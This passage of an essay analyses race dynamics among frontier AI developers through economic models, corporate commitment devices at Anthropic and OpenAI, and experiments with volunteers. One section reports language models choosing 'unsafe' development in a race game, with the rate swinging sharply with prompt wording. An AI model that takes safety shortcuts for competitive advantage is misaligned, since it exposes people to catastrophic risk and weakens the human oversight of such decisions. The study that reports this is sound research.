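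Armstrong and his co-authors reached nearly the opposite conclusion about transparency because the teams in their model act only once. A team learns how strong its rivals are and chooses its precautions, and the race ends before its rivals can respond. The information therefore can't deter the team from cutting corners, and the team only learns how much it would gain by doing so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep making choices, so a firm that speeds up has to expect its rival to notice and speed up too.

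Which model fits better depends on how much time is left. Two developers that expect to compete for many years have time to notice cheating and respond. If they think superhuman intelligence is three months away, a response may come too late to matter, and news that a rival is level with them could set off the sprint that Armstrong's team feared. An evaluator might reduce this danger by confirming that a developer kept to an agreed limit without publishing how close it was to the next breakthrough.

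### One developer's restraint against a common rule

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leading firm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models three developers that each add to the danger. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capability research during a "takeoff", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent of the computing power, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the business of all three.

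Gan identifies two forces that make developers go faster than they would if they decided together. The first is competition for a commercial prize. A developer that arrives a year before a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5, but the others lose whatever it wins, so the group gains nothing when everyone hurries. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a developer's speed endangers all three developers, but it considers only its own loss, a third of the total.

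To measure these forces, Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer will accept it. If the three developers decided together, the answer would be 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate. For a developer that decides alone, it is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of developers, r is the discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3 percent. A racing developer thus demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the group would, and nearly all of the difference comes from the contest.

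| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

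A common rule that also raised safety research to 25 percent of computing power would lower the probability of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. But if developers had to devote 25 percent to safety and could still choose their own speed, they would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, would not slow the race.

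The common rule in the bottom row cuts capability research from half of all computing power to less than a thousandth, which is much closer to a halt than to what Amodei means by pacing. The version with a 12-month limit looks more like something a legislature might pass, and it leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

If only one developer adopted the 0.06 percent limit, its two rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring. The restrained developer would also have an incentive to speed up again. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company was calling for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause together.

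All these figures depend on scenario inputs, which Gan says are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how strong the contest must be for them to do so. The model therefore shows what a common rule would change if a race lasted 18 months and carried a 75 percent risk, but not whether a real race would do either. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent and the contest explains less of the difference.

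For some inputs the calibration fails, meaning that no strength of contest would make developers choose the 50 percent share. This happens under any of these conditions:

- The takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at full speed.
- The risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- A year's pause for safety research would still leave a risk above about 49 percent.
- More than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having a powerful model in use, as opposed to training a stronger one.

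The limit on risk may matter most, because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report medians of 5 to 10 percent. But those surveys don't cover a takeoff at full speed, when the risk could well be higher. The developers also wouldn't necessarily slow down if the calibration failed. With a takeoff of 9 or 12 months and the original strength of contest, they race harder and put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research.

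### More developers, more speed

The number of competitors also affects how fast developers race. In Gan's model, two developers use 11 percent of their computing power for capability research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four use 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk. Each developer keeps its own computing power, so adding developers also increases the industry's total.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When the same pool is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

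They also find that above a critical number of firms, reaching the goal has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. In an article from their university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain how a company's leaders can sincerely warn of disaster while spending billions to go faster. Bueno de Mesquita notes that they also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a common rule would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

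The same critical number determines whether giving each firm more resources makes the race safer or more dangerous. Dziuda suggests that a government might do best to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have enough resources for safety as well as speed. Limits on chips could therefore make the race more dangerous if there are only a few developers.

The researchers are more hopeful than Gan about what one firm can do. They expect that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its rivals will slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, but by speeding up if it is small.

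### The selfish reason to stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm loses its future profits in a disaster, but the people who run it don't die. The two economists acknowledge that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about losses beyond their own profits. Some people go further and argue that anyone who understood the danger would stop even without a law.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would rush to build a machine it expected to kill its own people, just as no nuclear power has started a war it expected to destroy it. The argument holds only if governments are nearly certain of disaster. The supplement concedes that a state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Many AI leaders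 say they believe the odds are closer to these than to certain death.

How high the danger must be depends on how a developer compares disaster with victory. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a philosophy teacher works this out for two players who can each build superhuman AI or refrain. If winning is worth W and disaster costs D, a player whose rival refrains should also refrain once the probability of disaster exceeds

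W ÷ (W + D)

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, have both given probabilities of disaster of at least 10 percent. A commenter replied that winning could be worth more to the people in charge than assumed in the post, since superhuman AI might save them from dying of old age.

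Below the threshold, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by building whatever the other does. Above it, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to build only if the other builds. Fear of disaster doesn't stop a race that has already begun, because the post assumes that only the winner's AI matters and that every builder's AI is equally likely to be safe. If the rival is going to build anyway, the risk of disaster is the same whether or not the player joins in, so only the prize affects the player's decision.

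The risk of catastrophe still affects a player's choice if the player can make the world safer by stopping alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of two states. A state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while one that pauses to maximise safety might still win, and would then win safely. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race where small differences in capability matter a good deal. A state will pause alongside its rival if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad or worse.

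Self-interested rivals can therefore pause together at a much lower level of fear than one would need to stop alone. Behaviour so far suggests that fear has not reached the higher level. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. The models of states may not fully apply to companies, whose leaders answer to investors and can leave for a rival. But those leaders would still have to consider whether stopping alone would make them any safer.

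### Competing on safety

In every race model above, safety slows a developer down and wins it nothing in return. Amodei disputes this with the idea of a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety as well as capability. In the November essay, Amodei stresses that this means showing that a responsible practice is feasible and letting competition push other companies to adopt it, not building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

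The main example is hiring. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the company asks them to tell the employers they turned down. Once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

In Armstrong's model, this would let a team that took precautions regain part of the speed it lost by attracting better staff. If it regained half, the probability of disaster among five fully hostile teams that know nobody's capability would fall from 60 to 20 percent. In Gan's model, the odds of winning the prize would have to depend on a developer's reputation for safety as well as its arrival date. If developers published safety methods that others could use, Fudenberg and Koh's threshold would rise faster, which would make pacing easier to sustain.

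These changes could be large, but there is little evidence that they apply to the real industry. Amodei is reporting on a strategy that Anthropic itself invented, and gives no figures for how often rivals copied a practice or what it cost them. Employees may well prefer a company that publishes its safety tests, but it is less clear that they or customers would stay with one that fell six months behind because it waited for better tests. Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company has more influence over others when it leads, although leading also speeds up the whole field. A developer that slowed down enough to lose its lead would also lose some of this influence.

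In the September essay, Amodei treats embedded evaluators as a step Anthropic can take alone, but he thinks limiting the rate of progress requires coordination across the industry and, for some measures, government support. His own plan therefore doesn't rely on the race to the top to set the speed of development.

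## Why a promise made early may not be kept late

The hope that one developer's restraint will slow its rivals depends on a credible promise. A developer can make such a promise years before it has to act on it, and may intend to keep it. But the developer gives up little by pausing while superhuman intelligence seems far away, and a great deal once it seems near. It also gets much of the benefit of the promise early.

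Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when announced but no longer best for its maker when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that the government would never build dams there, nobody would move in. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. Everyone can see this in advance, so people build the houses, and then the army's engineers build the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. A government wants inventors to expect protection, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it.

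In Kydland and Prescott's analysis, the best plan takes into account how a later policy affects people's earlier decisions. Once people have made those decisions, a government that does what is best from then on ignores that effect, even if it is far-sighted and its goals haven't changed. For an AI developer, the earlier decisions are those of recruits who joined because of a safety promise, customers who trusted it and legislators who saw less need for a law.

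### A promise at two dates

Suppose Corvane promises to pause for three months if one of its models fails a safety test. The numbers are again invented:

- The promise brings early benefits of $20 billion: $8 billion from customers' trust, $7 billion from better staff and $5 billion from lighter regulation.
- There is a 30 percent chance that a model will fail the test later, when the prize is near.
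- Pausing would then cost Corvane three months' lead, which it values at $50 billion.
- Breaking the promise would cost it $15 billion in resignations, lost customers and new laws.

At the first date, a promise that Corvane is certain to keep has an expected cost of 0.3 × $50 billion, or $15 billion. The benefits are $20 billion, so the promise is worth making. At the second date, the model has failed and Corvane has already received the $20 billion. A pause would now cost it $50 billion and a breach would cost $15 billion, so it breaks the promise.

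Corvane will keep its word only if

cost of pausing < cost of breaking the promise + expected penalty

The early benefits don't appear in this inequality. An expected penalty of more than $35 billion would reverse the decision. If the chance of punishment is one in four, the fine would have to exceed $140 billion.

Outsiders can do this calculation too, and what they conclude determines what the promise is worth at the first date.

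| Corvane's promise | Value when Corvane makes it |
|---|---|
| No promise | 0 |
| Binding, and outsiders know it | $5 billion |
| Not binding, and outsiders expect a breach | 0 |
| Not binding, but outsiders trust it | $15.5 billion |

Corvane gains $5 billion by accepting a binding constraint if outsiders are sceptical, but $15 billion by remaining unconstrained if they are trusting. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to accept a real constraint only if its recruits, customers and regulators are hard to fool.

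### Gaining by giving up options

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explained how people can gain by removing their own later options. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

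Schelling pointed out that the bet is weak because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. Whether a commitment device (an arrangement that penalizes someone for breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible) works therefore depends on who can undo it and what they would want in return. Corvane would pay up to $35 billion to escape its promise, so a third party that would settle for less can't hold it to its word. A third party could enforce the pause without any fine if it had no share in the prize and Corvane could neither pay nor replace it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) mentions an everyday version, trucks with signs announcing that the driver doesn't control the alarm and locks.

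A company can also stake its reputation on a promise. Schelling noted that this works only if others can see whether it kept its word and if it will have later dealings in which its reputation matters. Both conditions are only weakly met when a developer is training a secret model that it expects to decide the race. For threats, Schelling proposed splitting one large commitment into a series of small ones, so that people can see the first few carried out. Anthropic's 14-day waits could build a record in this way, but a company that has kept several easy promises may still break one that requires a large sacrifice.

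### Anthropic's structure

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic says this status gives its board "legal latitude" but does not make directors accountable to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, uses stronger language, saying the company is "required to balance" stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people it affects and its public purpose. But a board could balance these and still decide to continue training. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over how the board balances them, and the board and a majority of the voting stock can give up the status unless the company's charter sets a higher requirement. The status makes a pause easier to defend in court but adds no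 penalty for continuing.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought this legal latitude was not enough. The Trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and its one special share lets them elect and remove most directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Trust elects four of the seven directors and that trustees choose new trustees. The founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and so decides the other three seats. On paper, the Trust is close to the third party Corvane would need, because the trustees wouldn't share in the $50 billion.

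Stockholders may be able to override the Trust, however. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and said that the required majorities would rise as the Trust gained power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood that October, and presumed that the override was in the trust agreement, which was not public. After Anthropic filed its prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust.

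If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can undo the device have a great deal to gain from building superhuman AI. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which weakens the financial motive for building superhuman AI but not the wish to be the one who builds it. The need for employees' agreement could still restrain the founders, since many employees joined because of the company's safety practices.

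The Trust also acts slowly and indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If Anthropic's chief executive broke a promise to pause, the trustees would have to find out, disagree and replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. A vacancy can weaken the Trust further. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and loops reports that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors appointed by the Trust and three others, and the chief executive could break most ties. The Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

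Even a fully independent Trust wouldn't be bound to enforce a pause. It decides who sits on the board, and its trustees could sincerely conclude that humanity would be better off if Anthropic kept going.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and its Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, the nonprofit's board kept control, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was an unusual commitment device because it limited how much investors could gain, which gave them less reason to push the company to break its promises.

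In November 2023 the board used its control to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within days. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board. The board still had its legal power, but staff and an investor with money at stake had made using it ruinous for the company.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which removed the caps on investors' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept formal control through the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

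OpenAI couldn't easily make this change alone, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court. They agreed not to object after obtaining several conditions. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a release. That duty is stricter than one to balance profits against the mission, and a state official is harder to buy off than an investor. The protection is weakest in day-to-day judgment, because the nonprofit and the corporation started with almost the same board members, and an attorney general would struggle to tell whether a particular training run was consistent with the mission.

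The most radical early promise is in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from 2018. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave a typical trigger as "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

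If OpenAI kept this promise, the race would have one fewer competitor when it was most dangerous. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close, whether it is safety-conscious and what assistance means. If two companies were almost level, each could think that the other should be the one to help. No rival has signed the Charter as a contract, so none could easily enforce it in court, and OpenAI can rewrite it. The promise also closely fits the two-date example. In 2018 OpenAI gave up almost nothing by making it, and it could reassure recruits who worried about a race. Keeping it now could mean using a company worth $1.25 trillion to help a competitor.

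### Contracts with outsiders

A developer could instead make its promise to someone who can sue. Schelling observed that a corporation's right to be sued gives it the power to make a promise, because nobody would lend to or work with a company that they couldn't hold to its word. Corvane might sign a contract to pay an outside body $40 billion if it trained a model that had failed the test.

The other party can always release Corvane from its promise, so it matters who that party is. A chip supplier that owned shares in Corvane would probably prefer the training to continue, and a government agency might change its mind after an election. Schelling suggested betting with many people, because it would be hard to negotiate with all of them. A large payment may also be unenforceable, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the loss the other side could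 expect, and it is hard to say what an outside body would lose if Corvane skipped a pause.

The largest contracts that developers have signed make safety promises harder to keep. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Suppliers can sue for this money whether or not Anthropic is training a new model. During a pause in training, the chips could still serve customers or run safety research, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. Still, a company that has to pay for so much computing power needs to grow fast, and its suppliers can enforce their contracts far more easily than the public can enforce any promise made to it.

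### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional promise takes the form "we will pause if our rivals do". Suppose a three-month pause by every developer would cost Corvane only $5 billion in delayed sales, because no rival would gain ground on it. That is less than the $15 billion it would lose by breaking its word. Under this promise, Corvane would never have to give up $50 billion by pausing while others continued, which addresses the fear of being the only one to stop. The promise also gives rivals a reason to pause, because Corvane would then pause too.

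Corvane might still want to cheat while its rivals wait. If each month of lead is worth about $17 billion and rivals resume as soon as they notice, cheating pays if Corvane can hide it for more than about 18 days. Inspectors who could discover secret training within two weeks would be enough to deter Corvane from cheating in this example. Developers would also need a shared starting date, because two companies that have each promised to follow the other could both wait forever.

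The condition causes more trouble if each developer judges for itself whether its rivals have met it. A developer can't see its rivals' unreleased models and may have to rely on rumours, job advertisements and electricity use. Suppose two developers review the evidence every month, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has resumed. If a developer that makes this mistake resumes work, and the other then resumes in response, the chance that the pause lasts a year is only 8 percent, even though both developers are honest.

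A developer that wants to proceed will find it easy to make this mistake. Schelling noticed that people about to back down look for "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment", preferably one that convinces the other side. A developer could decide that its rival's model is comparable to its own, or that a rival's pause doesn't count because it is still improving an older model. Schelling advised people making threats to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion", and the advice applies equally well here. Embedded evaluators or a public agency could check a condition such as "no company runs more than a stated number of chips on a single training run" more easily than "no rival is racing".

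It also matters which rivals a promise depends on. If it depends on every serious developer in the world, one company that refuses can release all the others. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, but its six-week training delay came a month later. So a company can do more than its conditional promise requires, at least when the delay is short.

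### The case for flexibility

Binding promises have a drawback, because a rule written years ahead may be wrong. If the test that Corvane's model failed turned out to be faulty, a company that couldn't change its policy would lose $50 billion for no gain in safety. In their main argument for rules, Kydland and Prescott assumed that everyone agreed on the goal and that the government knew what its policies would do. Nobody knows that much about how a frontier model will behave in three years, or which tests will matter. Anthropic gave a similar reason for making its Trust amendable, saying that such structures are rarely right the first time.

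In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training at a fixed danger threshold. Semafor reported that a board member defended the change as an alternative to tying the company "to the mast". The phrase alludes to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens and had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew their song would make him want to steer towards them, which would be a mistake. A developer close to superhuman intelligence will know more than it did when it wrote its rules, but it will also be under more temptation. If it abandons a rule, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the reason was new knowledge or temptation.

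The other argument for flexibility is that a company held rigidly to its promises may lose the lead to a less careful one. An Anthropic executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Suppose Corvane has a 60 percent chance of winning the race and would then run a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. A pause would halve that risk but cut its chance of winning to 40 percent. If its only rival would run a 30 percent risk, the pause raises the overall risk from 18 to 20 percent. If the rival would run a 10 percent risk, the pause lowers the overall risk from 10 to 8 percent. The pause reduces the overall risk only if the rival would run a risk below 20 percent.

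The argument can therefore be correct, but it depends on how careless the rival is, which Corvane estimates itself. Every developer can believe that it is the most careful, but at most one is right. A company that merely wanted to proceed would give the same argument, so outsiders can learn very little from it about the company's motives.

Outsiders can learn more from what the company will accept in place of the old rule. A company that is worried about a faulty test could let an independent body grant exceptions, while one that wants to proceed regardless has a reason to keep that decision for itself. A company that loosens a rule just after a model fails a test is also more suspect than one that loosened it a year before. Neither sign is conclusive. An honest company may doubt that outsiders understand its models, and a dishonest one may accept evaluators it expects to be weak.

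Delaying amendments would preserve some flexibility while preventing a company from rewriting a rule just when it is tempted to break it. Schelling noted that American negotiators can hold a firm position if the law limits what they may offer and Congress won't meet in time to change it. Similarly, a developer could let any loosening of its safety framework take effect only after twelve months, with an independent body able to approve urgent corrections sooner. A company that believed superhuman intelligence was six months away would still be bound by its old rules during the period that mattered most. The delay would have to be in a law, or in a charter that the company's leaders couldn't amend alone, because otherwise they could abolish the delay and then the rule.

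## Experiments with people, language models and auditors

In economic models, developers work out which choice benefits them most and make it. Real people may be more careful or more reckless. Researchers can't run a controlled experiment on a frontier developer, but they have given volunteers a choice between speed and safety, and have tested at real factories whether auditors report honestly on the firms that pay them.

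### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to act for a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice.

| Choices in a round | Steps forward | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
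| Both safe | 1 each | 1 each |
| One safe, one unsafe | Safe 1, unsafe 1.5 | Safe 0.6, unsafe 2.4 |
| Both unsafe | 1.5 each | 2 each |

The unsafe option earned a player more in every round, whatever the rival did. At the end of the race, the player who had gone furthest won 100 points, or 50 if the two tied, but a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, and losers faced no such risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

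Suppose the maximum risk of a setback is 60 percent, and in the first round Ana plays safe while Ben plays unsafe. Ana earns 0.6 points and moves 1 step. Ben earns 2.4 points and moves 1.5 steps, and his risk is 60 percent because all his choices have been unsafe. In the second round both play unsafe. Each earns 2 points and moves 1.5 steps, so Ben leads by 3 steps to 2.5 and by 4.4 points to 2.6. Ana now has a 30 percent risk and is as far behind as she was after the first round. She can catch up only if Ben plays safe in a later round.

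In a race of average length, nine rounds, two players who always played safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always played unsafe could expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Mutual safety was therefore much better at the two higher risk levels, but it was easy to exploit. A player whose rival always played safe could win the whole prize with a single unsafe move. Even at the 90 percent level, that move carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player could expect about 99 points in total.

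The 340 people who finished the experiment played unsafe more often than not. From the second round on, the average player did so 64 percent of the time at the lowest risk level and 56 percent of the time at both the 60 and 90 percent levels. The researchers found no difference between those two higher levels, a comparison they had planned in advance. Each person's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict whether they would play unsafe.

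They then looked for other patterns, so the remaining findings are more tentative. The clearest pattern was that people tended to follow their rival. For a player who was roughly level and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Some of this may not be imitation, because two people who both like the unsafe option will look as if they are copying each other. When the analysis gave each pair its own baseline, the ratio fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

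The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of playing unsafe, so the player who was behind took more risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out a control for each player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those in the lead were no more careful than those behind.

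If developers behave like these players, one company's visible shortcut could lead its rivals to take shortcuts too. But the unsafe option in this game broke no law or promise, so the experiment measured how tempted players were to take risks, not whether they would disobey a rule. A setback in the game hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt others too. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

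### Language models in the same race

A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into the same game, each playing against itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent, compared with 56 percent for people. The table shows how five of the models responded to the maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round.

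| Player | Unsafe at 10 percent risk | Unsafe at 60 percent risk | Unsafe at 90 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 percent | 56 percent | 56 percent |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 percent | 15 percent | 15 percent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 percent | 50 percent | 57 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 percent | 72 percent | 54 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 percent | 80 percent | 70 percent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 percent | 71 percent | 63 percent |

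Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reacted more strongly to risk than any of these. It played unsafe almost every time at the lowest level of risk and almost never at the highest. Most of the models also played in only a few ways. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns of play, the people's games included every pattern, but all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

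These models are not reliable stand-ins for the companies that made them, because their choices depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. Describing the company's executive as fond of risk instead of cautious raised the unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear whether a model playing this game understands it. The researchers tested comprehension on another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

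A model in this game also has no money at stake, no staff who might resign and no regulator to face. The results would matter more if developers let AI systems decide when to skip a test, because one sentence in a prompt could then change the company's safety policy. OpenAI says people still make such decisions.

### A danger whose threshold nobody knows

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Similarly, climate negotiators don't know how much warming would set off abrupt and irreversible changes. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) turned the negotiators' problem into a game for 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, without telling them that it was about the climate.

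The students played in groups of ten. Each student could put up to 20 chips into a common pool. Ten of these chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost money, usually €15. Before contributing, each member proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution. Everyone could see the pledges, which were not binding.

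Some groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A computerised wheel picked the number after they had contributed. In some groups the loss was also uncertain, and could be anything from €10 to €20.

| What the group didn't know | Average pledge per person | Average contribution per person | Groups that avoided the loss |
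|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 chips | 15.1 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 14.4 chips | 15.6 chips | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 15.8 chips | 7.7 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 chips | 8.0 chips | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold is known, each member's share can decide whether the group reaches it. If the other nine have put in 135 chips, the tenth can pay €6 for the last 15 and avoid losing €15. No single contribution is decisive when the threshold is unknown. Suppose the members have already put in all 100 of their cheap chips. One more chip costs its giver €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each member, on top of the usual €0.05, so the ten members together gain €2 but the giver gets back only €0.20. If everyone had given all 20 chips, each would have ended with €10 of their original €11 and the danger would have been gone.

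The students also kept their promises less often when they didn't know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged, but when they didn't, 82 percent gave less. That figure was 75 percent if the loss was uncertain too. Average pledges were slightly higher when the threshold was unknown. Answers to a questionnaire suggest that many students used their proposals to encourage others to give. A developer could likewise call for restraint mainly to get its rivals to slow down.

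Later experiments add qualifications. Barrett and Dannenberg found in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that cooperation survives if the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did worst when they didn't know the odds of each possible threshold, though early signs that members were willing to contribute helped. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that another study found no significant difference between known and unknown odds. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold.

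AI developers don't know the range of capability in which danger begins, let alone whether every level in that range is equally likely to be the threshold. Each can therefore tell itself that its next model will probably be safe, and that stopping would mean giving up a great deal for a small reduction in risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rival firms can agree to pace, but both know where the threshold is. If developers don't know, pacing may be harder to sustain than it is in the model. The students coped well with not knowing how large the loss would be, so developers may not need to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, as long as they agree on where the danger starts.

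A government could replace the unknown threshold with a known legal one, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, so that developers knew exactly what they had to do. But crossing the legal limit wouldn't in itself cause a disaster, so developers would need a reason to comply other than the fear that kept the students cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. This gave each country a reason to join if the others did. Denying advanced chips to developers that rejected a common limit might work similarly.

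### From volunteers to executives

Both games were short and the sums were small. Participants in the AI race game earned £2 for about 20 minutes plus a bonus of at most £5, and the prize for winning was worth £2. Their average age was about 28, and 44 percent were South African. Neither study compared its participants with executives.

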